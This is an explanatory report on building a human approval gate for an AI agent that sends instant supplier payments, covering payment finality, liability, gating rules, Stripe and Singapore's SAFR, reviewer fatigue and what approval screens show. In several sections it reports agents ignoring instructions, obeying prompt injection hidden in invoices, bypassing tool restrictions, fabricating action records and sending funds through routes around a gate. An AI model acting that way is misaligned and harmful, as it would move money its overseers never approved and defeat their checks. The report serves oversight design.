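# Designing a human approval gate for an AI agent that makes irreversible bank transfers

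## What an approval gate does, and when a bank transfer cannot be undone

An approval gate holds a payment proposed by software until a person, called the reviewer, approves or refuses it. Here the software is an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a task by taking actions in other systems, in this case preparing and submitting payments. Companies have long required a second signature on large cheques and a second login on large wires, but an agent can prepare hundreds of payments while a clerk works through a handful. An instant transfer then reaches the recipient's account within seconds of release, so the reviewer is the only slow part of the process.

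The rest of this report uses an invented company, with invented figures, as its example. The company's agent prepares 400 supplier payments a day. Of these, 60 go to a reviewer, 30 of them in the busiest hour, and the other 340 go out without review. Among the payments that reach a reviewer, 1 in 200 is wrong. The most important payment in the example is a $240,000 instant transfer to a supplier whose bank details changed nine days ago. The supplier may have switched banks, or a fraudster may have written in its name, and the company would see the same change in either case. *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a report from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US regulator of national banks. The article treats a changed supplier account as something the sending bank should verify before it releases the money.

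### From invoice to settlement

The $240,000 payment goes through six steps.

1. The supplier's invoice arrives. The agent reads it, matches it to a purchase order and takes the account number from the company's supplier records, where the new number replaced the old one nine days ago.
2. The agent prepares a payment order, which is an instruction to a bank to pay a stated amount to a stated account. The order also specifies a payment rail, the system that carries a transfer between banks. Here the rail is FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service.
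3. The gate holds the order and the reviewer looks at it. No money has moved, and a refusal costs the company a delay.
4. The reviewer approves, and the company's payment software releases the order to the company's bank.
5. The bank confirms that the order came through the agreed security procedure and that the account holds enough money. It then sends an order of its own into FedNow.
6. FedNow passes that order to the supplier's bank. If the supplier's bank accepts, the Federal Reserve moves the money between the two banks and the supplier's bank credits the account.

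Steps 5 and 6 take seconds, so the company has very little time to cancel during them. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that US states have adopted for business transfers, lets a customer cancel an order if the cancellation reaches its bank in time for the bank to act before accepting the order. A bank accepts an order by executing it. If a wire sits in a queue overnight, the customer could have hours to cancel, but FedNow is too fast for anyone to call the bank in time. In practice, the company's last chance to stop the $240,000 is step 4, when it releases the order.

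FedNow has no built-in holding period, meaning a delay between approval and release during which a company can still cancel a transfer. Under the federal rules for the service, *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (eCFR, 2022), a sender may not submit an order for execution on a later day unless its Federal Reserve Bank has agreed in writing. A company that wants a holding period therefore has to create one in its own software or arrange it with its bank.

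Under the same rules, a recipient's bank must normally credit the recipient immediately after accepting the order. Before accepting, it may ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient is not entitled to the money. This helps when the receiving account already looks suspicious to the bank, but it does little for a company whose mistake is in its own supplier records, which the bank cannot see.

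A payment can also go through with the wrong name on it. A Federal Reserve Bank that acts as the recipient's bank may rely on the account number even when the number and the name belong to different people, if it does not know of the mismatch. Under the eCFR text, it has no duty to check for one. Article 4A gives ordinary banks much the same protection. Payee verification exists because of this gap. It checks, before the payment is sent, whether the name given matches the holder of the receiving account.

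### Five payment rails compared

Finality is the point after which the sender has no right to take a transfer back. Payment systems differ in when a transfer becomes final and in their operating hours. The table compares FedNow with SEPA Instant (the euro instant-transfer scheme), UK Faster Payments, Fedwire (the Federal Reserve's older service for large transfers) and, for contrast, the US Automated Clearing House (ACH), which carries payroll and many supplier payments in batches.

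| Rail | Operating hours | When the sender loses control | What the sender may request afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNow | All day, every day | When its bank executes the order; the money arrives within seconds | A return, which the recipient's bank may decline |
| SEPA Instant | All day, every day | When its bank receives the order; the money arrives within ten seconds | A recall, for example for a duplicate or a fraud; success usually depends on the recipient's consent |
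| UK Faster Payments | All day, every day | When its bank receives an order for immediate payment; the money usually arrives within seconds | Its bank's help in tracing the money and asking for it back |
| Fedwire | 22 hours each business day, from 9 p.m. Eastern the evening before until 7 p.m. | When its bank executes the order; payment to the receiving bank is final at once | A return, which the receiving bank may decline |
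| US ACH | Set processing windows on business days | After its bank sends the batch, though a limited right to reverse survives | A reversal within five banking days of settlement, for listed errors only |

The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025) describe a service that settles payments one at a time, around the clock, and gives recipients full access to the funds immediately. They also list a "return request" message, which a bank can use to ask another bank to return a payment. The money moves back only if the second bank sends a new payment.

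Fedwire payments are as final as FedNow payments, but Fedwire's shorter hours can leave time to catch a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly approves a Fedwire payment at 8 p.m. Eastern on a Friday, the transfer cannot go out before Sunday evening, so the company may have the weekend to notice the error and cancel. FedNow would send the same payment on Friday night, after the people who might notice the error have gone home.

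ACH is the real exception. Under the rules of Nacha, the association that governs the network, a company that has paid the wrong recipient, paid the wrong amount or paid twice can send a reversing entry, without the other bank's consent, to pull the money back out of the recipient's account. The company cannot use this right to take back a correct payment it regrets, and the reversal fails if the account is empty or closed. Moving the $240,000 from FedNow to ACH would give the company a chance to recover a mistaken payment, but the supplier would wait longer for the money.

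Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 per claim when fraudsters trick a consumer, very small business or small charity into sending a Faster Payment, whether or not anyone recovers the transfer. The scheme does not cover mistakes that involve no fraud, and a company making 400 supplier payments a day would probably be too big to qualify.

### What "irreversible" leaves open

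An irreversible transfer is one that the sender has no right to recall, though some of the money may still come back. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a payment under Article 4A, a cancellation takes effect only if that bank agrees and the order was unauthorised or mistakenly duplicated a payment, paid someone not entitled to the money, or paid too much. The bank may then recover from the recipient whatever the law of mistake and restitution allows. An honest supplier who was paid $240,000 twice will usually return the extra payment, but a thief will have emptied the account.

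The best-known US figures on recovery come from the Recovery Asset Team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which tries to freeze money that fraud victims have sent to domestic accounts. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the victim asks its own bank for a recall or reversal and a hold-harmless letter or letter of indemnity (essentially a promise to cover the other bank if returning the money turns out to be wrong). The victim also files a detailed complaint with the centre. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze.

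In 2025 the team handled 3,574 incidents with losses of $832,965,941, and banks froze $507,042,623. The average loss was about $233,000, close to the invented company's payment. The FBI divides the frozen sum by the losses and calls the result, 61%, a recovery rate.

The 61% is the share of dollars frozen, which is different from the chance of getting the $240,000 back. The recipient cannot withdraw frozen money, but the victim may wait a long time for it or receive only part. Because the figure counts dollars, a few large freezes could raise it even if most victims recovered nothing. It also covers only cases in which somebody noticed the fraud, reported it with usable bank details and met the criteria for action. A company that discovers a wrong payment when it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month is in a worse position than most of those victims.

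The 61% figure may also be biased in the other direction, because it covers only fraud. An agent can also pay an honest supplier twice or misplace a decimal point. Those errors are often easier to correct, and few would be reported to the FBI. The rate for mistaken transfers in general could therefore be higher or lower than 61%. The figure shows that quick action sometimes works after a domestic fraud, but the company can't base a budget on it, especially for instant transfers, which the data do not separate from slower ones.

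### Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the agent must send every payment above $50,000 (another invented figure) to the gate but, through some fault, releases the $240,000 without stopping. Between the company and its bank, the company will usually bear the loss. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that if a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a commercial payment order generally binds the customer, even if the customer never authorised it.

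Article 4A lets customers avoid liability for a transfer if they can prove that the order came neither from anyone they had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got access through a source they controlled. This exception was written with outside thieves in mind. A company that gave the agent its credentials will find it hard to use.

Two court cases show that the victim of a fraudulent transfer may be unable to recover the money from a bank. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a federal appeals court left an escrow company with a $440,000 loss after criminals used its credentials to send a wire. The company had turned down the bank's offer of a system in which a second user approves each transfer. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a manufacturer had paid more than $550,000 to a fraudster's account after an email gave new bank details for one of its suppliers. The name on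 the payments did not match the name on the account, but another appeals court held that the credit union that received the money was not liable unless it actually knew of the mismatch.

*Choice Escrow* also suggests that a company can gain legal protection by making a second person's approval part of the security procedure it agrees with its bank. An order that arrives without that approval then falls outside the procedure, and a bank that executes it anyway has a much weaker claim to hold the company to it. A gate that exists only in the company's own software gives no such protection, because the bank does not know about it.

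Consumers are covered by different rules, but these don't give them much more protection. Goodwin explains that under US law, a transfer is presumed to be authorised when a consumer has handed over credentials for an agent to make payments, even if the agent then does something the consumer did not intend.

The law is least settled on disputes between an agent's user and the firm that provides the agent. No statute directly addresses these disputes, so courts would have to apply common-law principles and examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The law firm Goodwin therefore advises providers to keep a retrievable record of each authorisation and to add approval checkpoints for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment rails. This is only advice, since courts have yet to decide the question.

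Approval records can help or hurt the company's claim. If an agent bypasses the gate, the records help show that nobody approved the transfer. But once a reviewer has approved the $240,000, the company will probably struggle to argue that the agent acted without authority, even if the reviewer relied on a misleading summary that the agent wrote. If the company staffs the gate badly, the records may be little more than evidence against its claim.

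### Where practice stands in late 2026

Several large US financial firms have addressed the question of liability by barring outside AI agents from moving money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all took this position within one week in October.

Financial firms restrict AI agents in different ways. Citi bars third-party agents from logging in to customer accounts or making transactions in them, though customers can still give certain outside services read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Schwab lets language models connect through a channel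 it controls, and some clients trade that way, but it does not let the models move money. Its chief executive said the firm might see a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that many banks struggle to tell whether an agent's activity in an account follows the customer's instructions. It also reported that Morgan Stanley has begun to block third-party agents, although a spokesperson denied that the bank had seen rogue agents on its platforms. In June, two industry leaders had already told a conference that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026).

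Other firms have done the opposite. The brokerage Robinhood announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make credit card purchases without approving each transaction, Cohen noted. Payment companies such as Stripe fall in between, offering approval gates that a business can place before an agent's actions. Regulators have not settled the matter. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that they were examining how banks assign liability for agents' actions and whether those policies are unfair.

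These refusals mostly concern consumer-facing agents that log in with a customer's password, and JPMorgan described its current block as one for retail customers. They do not ban the invented company's project. A business that runs an agent inside its own payables system and sends orders through a channel its bank has agreed to is doing something different. It should still ask its bank before building anything, because the bank may also restrict how agents use credentials for business accounts.

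### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can make a false approval, by approving a transfer they should have refused, or a false refusal, by refusing a correct one. How often each can happen depends on the error rate, which is the share of proposed transfers reaching the reviewer that are wrong. At the invented company, the error rate is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. With 60 requests a day, that is 0.3 wrong requests a day, or roughly one every three working days.

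Over a year of 250 working days, the reviewers see 15,000 requests, 75 of which are wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they miss one in five of the wrong requests and refuse 2% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong requests (75) | Correct requests (14,925) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | 15 false approvals | 14,626 |
| Reviewer refuses | 60 | 299 false refusals |

Five out of every six refusals by these reviewers stop a correct payment, even though the reviewers look fairly good. People who keep hearing that they held up a legitimate supplier will be tempted to refuse less often. A reviewer who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time but would let through all 75 wrong payments, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of a gate. The company has to measure the share of wrong requests that get through (here 20%) separately from the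 share of correct requests that the gate holds up (here 2%).

The two mistakes also cost very different amounts, and this is where finality comes back in. Let *p* be the probability that a particular request is wrong, *L* the amount of the payment, *r* the fraction the company could expect to recover and *c* the cost of holding up a correct payment. If a false approval puts the whole amount at risk, approving costs *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. Refusal is the cheaper choice whenever

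*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L* × (1 − *r*)).

If holding the $240,000 for a day while somebody calls the supplier costs $200 in staff time and irritation, and the company expects to recover nothing from a mistaken payment, it should hold the payment whenever the chance of error exceeds about 1 in 1,200. If it assumes the FBI's 61% recovery rate, which is generous, the threshold is about 1 in 470. One in 200 of the company's requests is wrong, and this one is presumably riskier than average because the bank details changed recently, so the call is worth making on either assumption. Such calls do not catch mistakes in the 340 payments a day that skip the gate and go straight to the bank.

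## Choosing which transfers a person must approve

A short program chooses which 60 of the hypothetical company's 400 daily payments stop at the approval gate. It reads each payment order the agent prepares and blocks it, releases it to the bank, or holds it for a reviewer to decide.

Blocking suits orders that no reviewer should have the power to approve, such as a payment to someone under sanctions. If the answer is always no, asking a person only creates a chance that they will click yes. Release suits routine payments, such as $3,000 to a supplier the company has paid every month for years, with an invoice that matches the purchase order. A person should get the payments where the answer depends on something the software doesn't know, for example whether a supplier really changed banks. (The count of 400 leaves out the few orders a day that the program blocks.)

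### From 400 payments to 60 reviews

The rules below would produce 60 reviews a day. All the limits and counts are invented. The program applies the rules from top to bottom, and each payment counts only under the first rule it matches.

| A person must approve if | Payments a day | What this rule would let through on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is above $50,000 | 22 | A $49,900 payment to a thief, or a large invoice split into small payments |
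| The company has never paid this supplier before | 8 | A thief who takes over the record of an existing supplier |
| The supplier's bank details changed in the last 30 days | 4 | A thief who waits 31 days, or details that were wrong from the start |
| Payments to one account would pass $75,000 in seven days | 7 | A slow drain that stays under the limit |
| The account has already received two payments that day | 4 | A duplicate that goes out the next day |
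| The invoice, purchase order or delivery record is missing, or they disagree | 15 | A false invoice that matches a real purchase order |

The $240,000 payment counts under the amount rule, although the rule on changed bank details would have stopped it too. The gate should record both reasons, because a reviewer learns much more from "bank details changed nine days ago" than from "above $50,000".

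One rule can catch a transfer that another misses. If the agent splits a $120,000 invoice into three payments of $40,000, all three get past the amount rule, but the running total stops the second one. This works only if the program adds up payments by account number. If it adds them up by supplier name, a thief who uses one bank account for three fake suppliers gets a separate limit for each supplier.

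A payment that triggers none of the six rules is for $50,000 or less, goes to a supplier the company has paid before, uses an account that has not changed for 30 days and has complete paperwork. It can still be wrong, because a genuine supplier can bill twice for one delivery under different invoice numbers, and a dishonest employee can create a purchase order to support a false invoice.

Suppose the 60 reviewed payments total about $3 million a day and the 340 released ones about $2 million. The reviewers then see 15% of the payments and 60% of the money. But the table doesn't limit the total across all suppliers, and 340 payments of just under $50,000 would come to almost $17 million. The company therefore also needs limits on how much the program can release in a day, say $3 million, and on how fast the agent can submit orders. If the agent suddenly submits 500 orders in an hour, the program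 should block them all and alert someone who can switch the agent off, because sending them to the reviewers would overwhelm them.

A company can choose its limits by running a few months of past payments through draft rules and counting how many each rule would have held for approval. Suppose that lowering the amount limit to $10,000 would add 70 reviews a day and raise the share of the money that reviewers see from 60% to nearly 90%. The queue would more than double, so reviewers might read each request less carefully, which would reduce the benefit. The extra reviews would also take more staff time and delay payments to suppliers.

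Limits also tend to loosen with use. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, with no orderly way to narrow it again. A payment gate will face the same pressure whenever a reviewer asks why a familiar supplier keeps appearing in the queue. Any exemption the company grants should have an end date and a maximum amount.

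### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it into the agent's instructions, such as "ask a person before paying more than $50,000", but this is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. In 56 reports, the agent did not follow its instructions. Sometimes it ignored them, but in 28 cases the instructions had dropped out of its working memory when the software shortened a long session, which a better model alone would not fix.

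In another 21 reports, the agent followed an attacker's instructions hidden in something it read, which is known as prompt injection. This matters for payments because the agent reads invoices written by outsiders. If the agent also applies the $50,000 limit, instructions hidden in an invoice could lead it to ignore that limit. Wang and colleagues say that relying on an agent to interpret its own rules is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

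The company should therefore put the rules in a separate payment service that alone holds the bank credentials. The agent can propose a payment to this service but cannot send one itself. Similarly, the chief of Singapore's financial regulator, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers in November not to share their account logins with AI agents because safeguards were still too weak, according to *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026).

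Rules kept outside the agent work only if the agent can't bypass them. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents got past restrictions on their built-in file tools by typing commands instead. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's wording and missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks one deletion command doesn't block the many other ways to delete a file.

The agent might find a way to send money that bypasses the gate, such as a batch upload, a company card or an old connection to another payment provider. The company has to close these routes or run them through the same gate. The rules should read the amount and account number from the order that the bank will execute, and the date of any change to a supplier's record from the supplier database's own log. They should never rely on the agent's description of the payment. The agent must also not be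 able to edit the rules or approve changes to supplier records.

### Stripe's approval rules

The payment company Stripe offers an approval gate for money moving through its own system. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a business can tag an API key (the credential a program uses to identify itself) as belonging to an agent. When the agent uses that key to attempt an action that a rule covers, Stripe stops the action, returns an error to the agent and opens a request for a designated reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the action goes ahead automatically. If nobody approves it within 14 days, the request expires.

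A rule can require approval for an action or block it, depending on the amount, who is acting, or how many requests arrive in a given time. Stripe supplies default rules for an agent's outbound payments, transfers, payouts, refunds, subscription cancellations and currency conversions, but a business can change or delete them. The business can also require approval for changes to the approval rules themselves, which makes it harder to remove a limit quietly.

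Stripe's example conditions would pick out the invented company's 22 payments above $50,000, but not the 15 with missing or conflicting paperwork, because Stripe doesn't have the company's purchase orders. Stripe also allows only one active rule per action, so a business probably cannot require approval for payments above $50,000 and also block those above $1 million. It would have to add such rules in its own software.

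### Singapore's SAFR framework

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), written with eight companies including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. It is not regulatory guidance, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it does not indicate what future guidance will contain. MAS is separately finalising guidelines on AI risk, and it told parliament in August that they would cover agents, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

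SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent submits a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists four components that handle the record. An identity check confirms that the agent is registered. A rulebook supplies the applicable rules, and a "disposition engine" uses them to choose an outcome. An audit log records the decision in a form that shows any later tampering.

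The engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it, or "observe" it, which means executing it and flagging it for later review. A later review can't reverse an instant transfer, so "observe" can't replace the gate. It could still be useful for the 340 payments that skip the gate. If someone checks ten of them at random each day, the company will gradually learn what its rules miss.

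*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, lists five factors that guide the choice of outcome: reversibility, the amount at stake, the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and anything new or unusual about the action. The invented company's rules cover amounts and unusual activity but treat every payment rail alike. To account for reversibility, the company might keep the $50,000 limit for FedNow and allow $100,000 for ACH, where it has a limited right to reverse mistakes. IMDA, Singapore's information technology and media regulator, also includes irreversible actions among those that should need human approval.

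SAFR is weak where it relies on the agent's own account of its actions. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent fabricate a consistent record. His employer sells software that keeps an independent record, but the problem is real. Fintech News Singapore explains that an institution can either have the agent produce the record or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway looks safer for payments, since the agent's requests must pass through it even if the agent fails to produce a record.

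### What happens when people see too many prompts

Habituation is the tendency to start approving requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. The best data on it come from coding agents, which often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Of the 21 systems Wang and colleagues surveyed, 15 ask for approval this way, and one coding task can produce dozens of requests.

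Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear, so even a careful reader could have approved it. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports come from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it in public, so the figures don't measure how often automatic approval leads to damage, but they do show that overloaded users may abandon a gate altogether. In a payments department, a manager might do this by raising the limits or approving requests in bulk.

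In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure was 93% in March, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described people no longer paying close attention to what they were approving.

Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a perfect reviewer at the invented company would approve 99.5% of requests. A test that Anthropic ran with commands known to be dangerous is better evidence. The website Hyrax reports that testers caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands and did not get worse as the session went on.

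If payment reviewers tired in the same way, one person handling all 60 of the company's daily requests would review the last ten in the worst part of that range. Raising the number to 130 would add 70 requests at that level of attention. But payment reviewers may tire differently, because a shell command is harder to read than a payment request, and a programmer wants to finish a task, while the employee's job is to check payments. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier.

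The company still has reason to use human reviewers despite the classifier's lead. Wang and colleagues argue that software that judges an agent's actions can be misled by the same injected instructions as the agent, and that it may lack facts that only a person has. Their April 2026 survey found no system that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, though it was done before Anthropic made automatic screening the default on most of its plans. The testers' results weaken the case for sending every transfer to a person, but a classifier can't confirm a new account number by reading the email that contains it, so someone has to contact the supplier. The company should let software check what it can and send reviewers the payments that need outside information.

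### Where in the workflow to ask

An agent takes several steps before it proposes a payment, and a person could check its work after any of them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for choosing when an agent should stop and ask. They first watched eight people use agents. When the final result was wrong, most went back through the agent's steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from there.

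The model turns this pattern into an expected time. Suppose a user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then

*T* = *C* + *P*(no error) × *A* + Σ *P*(first error at step *m*) × (*D* + *F* + *R* + *B*).

*C* is the time the check takes, and *A* is the time left if the check finds no error. The sum runs over every step *m* between *i* and *j* where the first error could be. For each one, *D* is the time to find the error, *F* the time to explain the fix, *R* the time the agent takes to redo the work up to step *j*, and *B* the time to finish from the last correct step. The model works backwards from the end of the task and places each check where *T* is smallest. Checking more often adds to the time spent on checks (*C*), but leaving longer gaps adds to the time spent finding errors (*D*) and redoing work (*R*).

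Forty-eight participants then supervised simulated agents on three tasks: online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The agents' assumed accuracy was low. In the shopping task, for example, each of the eight steps had an 87.5% chance of being right, which gives a 34% chance of a run with no errors. Each participant did every task both with a single check at the end and with the intermediate checks the model chose.

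Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error was near the start and about 2% when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error was late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the result applies to agents that fail often. For an agent whose reviewed payments are wrong only 1 time in 200, extra checks would probably take more time than they saved.

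The model does not apply to the final transfer, because it assumes that the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the step. In the experiment, *R* was 10 or 20 seconds per step. If the agent sends $240,000 to a thief, repeating the step correctly sends another $240,000 and does not recover the first payment. *T* is measured in seconds, so it does not include the lost money.

The model's order of events is also wrong for a payment. The user inspects each step after the agent has carried it out, so the last check would come after the money had left. Zhou and colleagues recognise that some errors are irreversible, and they leave mandatory checks on high-stakes actions to future work. A payment gate needs such a check before it releases the money, however accurate the agent becomes.

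The model does fit the steps before release, when the company can still reread an invoice, match it to a different purchase order or correct an account number. Every later payment to a supplier repeats an error in that supplier's record, so this is the kind of early mistake for which the experiment found the largest savings.

### Reviewing a change of bank details when it is made

If a person had reviewed the new account number for the $240,000 payment on the day it was entered, the company would have had nine days to contact the supplier, with no money at risk. Refusing the change would have left the old number in place. Instead, a reviewer has to decide within minutes whether the new number is right, while the supplier waits and with no reliable way to get the money back once it is sent.

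The company can review changes early by storing a new account number as "pending" and keeping the old one active until someone confirms the change. Payments to the supplier wait in the meantime. The person confirming the change should call the supplier on a phone number the company already had, because a thief who asks for a new account can also supply a new phone number. Stripe offers a ready-made version of this check, which lets a business require approval whenever someone adds, updates or deletes a bank account kept there.

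Zhong and colleagues built a file system on the same principle. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, which the agent cannot do itself. The agent needs permission beforehand only to access sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. In 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system and interrupted the user less. A supplier database can hold changes to records for review in much the same way, with a separate gate for the transfer itself.

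Early review also means less work for reviewers. Suppose one supplier a day changes its bank details and then receives four payments over the next 30 days. Confirming the new details with one phone call avoids checking them four times. The company could then send only the first payment after each change to a reviewer, saving about three reviews a day. The invented company keeps the full 30-day rule as a second check, so its reviewers still see 60 payments a day.

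The second check is worth having because people make mistakes at both points. At the invented miss rate of one in five, a thief who changes a supplier's bank details has a 20% chance of receiving the first payment if only the payment is reviewed. With both checks, the chance falls to 4%, assuming the checks are independent. The real gain would be smaller if both reviewers relied on the same forged letter, so the second reviewer should see who confirmed the change, when, and how.

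The confirmation should apply to one account number. Just before release, the payment service must compare the number on the order with the number the supplier confirmed. If they differ, it should block the payment, even if a reviewer has approved it.

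## The facts a reviewer needs on screen

A reviewer who opens the $240,000 request knows only what the gate displays and what they can look up in the time available. In August 2020, Citibank sent out about $900 million by mistake after three people handled a payment on a screen that left out the most important fact.

### Citibank and the Revlon loan

Citibank was the administrative agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, which means it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Revlon also owed roughly $894 million in principal, which wasn't due for another three years.

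Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay the interest alone. Staff had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account so that only the interest left the bank. To do this, they had to set three lines on the screen, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The employee who entered the payment set only PRINCIPAL.

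Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* reports that the resulting screen showed the principal going to an internal general ledger account and an instruction to overwrite the default settlement. Anyone checking the entry would have hoped to see both. But without the other two settings, Flexcube applied its default and sent the principal to the lenders.

Citibank required one person to enter such a payment, a second to check it and a third to approve it. The trial court found that all three believed the PRINCIPAL setting was enough to send the principal to the internal account. The second person told the third by email that it was going there, and the third approved. Flexcube then warned that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, without giving the amount. Everyone expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning didn't look like a sign of trouble.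 Staff noticed the mistake the next day.

Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but a group of fund managers kept more than $500 million. In February 2021 the trial court let them keep it under New York's discharge-for-value doctrine, which can protect a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. Citigroup's chief executive called the mistake a "massive unforced error" (American Banker, *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*).

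A federal appeals court reversed the result on 8 September 2022. Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire* explains that the doctrine applies only if the debt is already payable and the recipient has no reason to suspect a mistake. Revlon's debt was not due for another three years. Hill (2022) reported in *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* that the appeals court called the lenders' gain a "huge windfall". Citibank won after two years in court over a payment that three people had handled.

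If the screen had shown that about $900 million would leave the bank for Revlon's lenders, all three could have compared that number with $7.8 million. Flexcube showed them settings, and they had to work out the consequences themselves. A fourth approver who held the same belief about the screen would probably have approved the payment too.

The approval screen should show how much money will leave the company and who will receive it. The gate should calculate both from the finished payment orders, after the software has applied all its defaults. If one approval releases a batch, the screen should show the total and list every recipient. If a transfer is supposed to stay inside the company, the screen should show that $0 will leave the company.

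### Eleven fields and their sources

A reviewer needs to see at least the amount and the recipient. The table lists the other facts a reviewer needs, the errors each fact can help the reviewer catch, and the system that should supply it.

| Field | Error it can expose | Where it must come from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact amount and currency | A misplaced decimal point, the wrong currency or an unintended total | The payment order that the payment service will release |
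| Account to be debited | A payment from the wrong subsidiary or from money set aside for wages | The payment order, with the account's name from the bank |
| Payee's legal name and account | A payment to a similarly named company or a mistyped account | The payment order for the number; the supplier database for the legal name |
| Payee verification result | An account that belongs to someone else | The company's bank or verification provider |
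| History with this payee | A duplicate, an unusual amount or a first payment to a new account | The company's ledger, matched to its bank statements |
| Age and origin of the bank details | A thief's account number in a real supplier's record | The supplier database's change log |
| Invoice and purchase order | A false, inflated or already paid invoice | The original invoice file; the purchasing system for the order and delivery record |
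| Instruction the agent was given | A payment nobody requested | The log of the system that sent the agent its task |
| Rail and finality | An instant transfer where a slower, reversible one would do | The payment order for the rail; a list kept by the finance team for the rules on recall |
| Deadline | False urgency | The payment terms in the signed contract |
| What could not be checked | A missing result that looks like a pass | The payment service's log of the checks it attempted |

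Differences in how people write numbers can cause large errors. A German supplier may write two thousand four hundred euros as 2.400,00. If the agent drops the punctuation and assumes the amount is in the company's usual currency, dollars, it prepares a payment of $240,000. The reviewer can catch this by comparing the payment with an image of the original invoice, but not by comparing it with text the agent extracted.

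The employee's instruction to the agent helps the reviewer catch a different kind of error. Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a second account. The agent could prepare an order that matches everything in the invoice, but the task log would show that the employee asked the agent only to pay the approved invoices due that day. The log must separate what the employee wrote from documents the agent read later.

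The deadline should come from the contract, because a thief who wants a quick approval can write "urgent" in an email. The reviewer also needs to know what happens if the payment is late. A reviewer who can see that interest starts only after five days knows there is time for a phone call, even if the payment is due today.

If the bank's verification service is down, the last field should show "not checked: service unavailable", because a reviewer could mistake a blank for a sign that nothing is wrong.

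### Why the agent's summary cannot be the source

An agent that has misread an invoice will repeat the mistake in any summary it writes for the reviewer, so a summary is a poor check on the payment, even though it would be easier to provide. If the agent misreads the amount as $240,000, the order and the summary will both show that figure, and the reviewer will see no discrepancy. The email at Citibank had the same problem, because its writer was mistaken about the settings in the same way as the person who had entered them.

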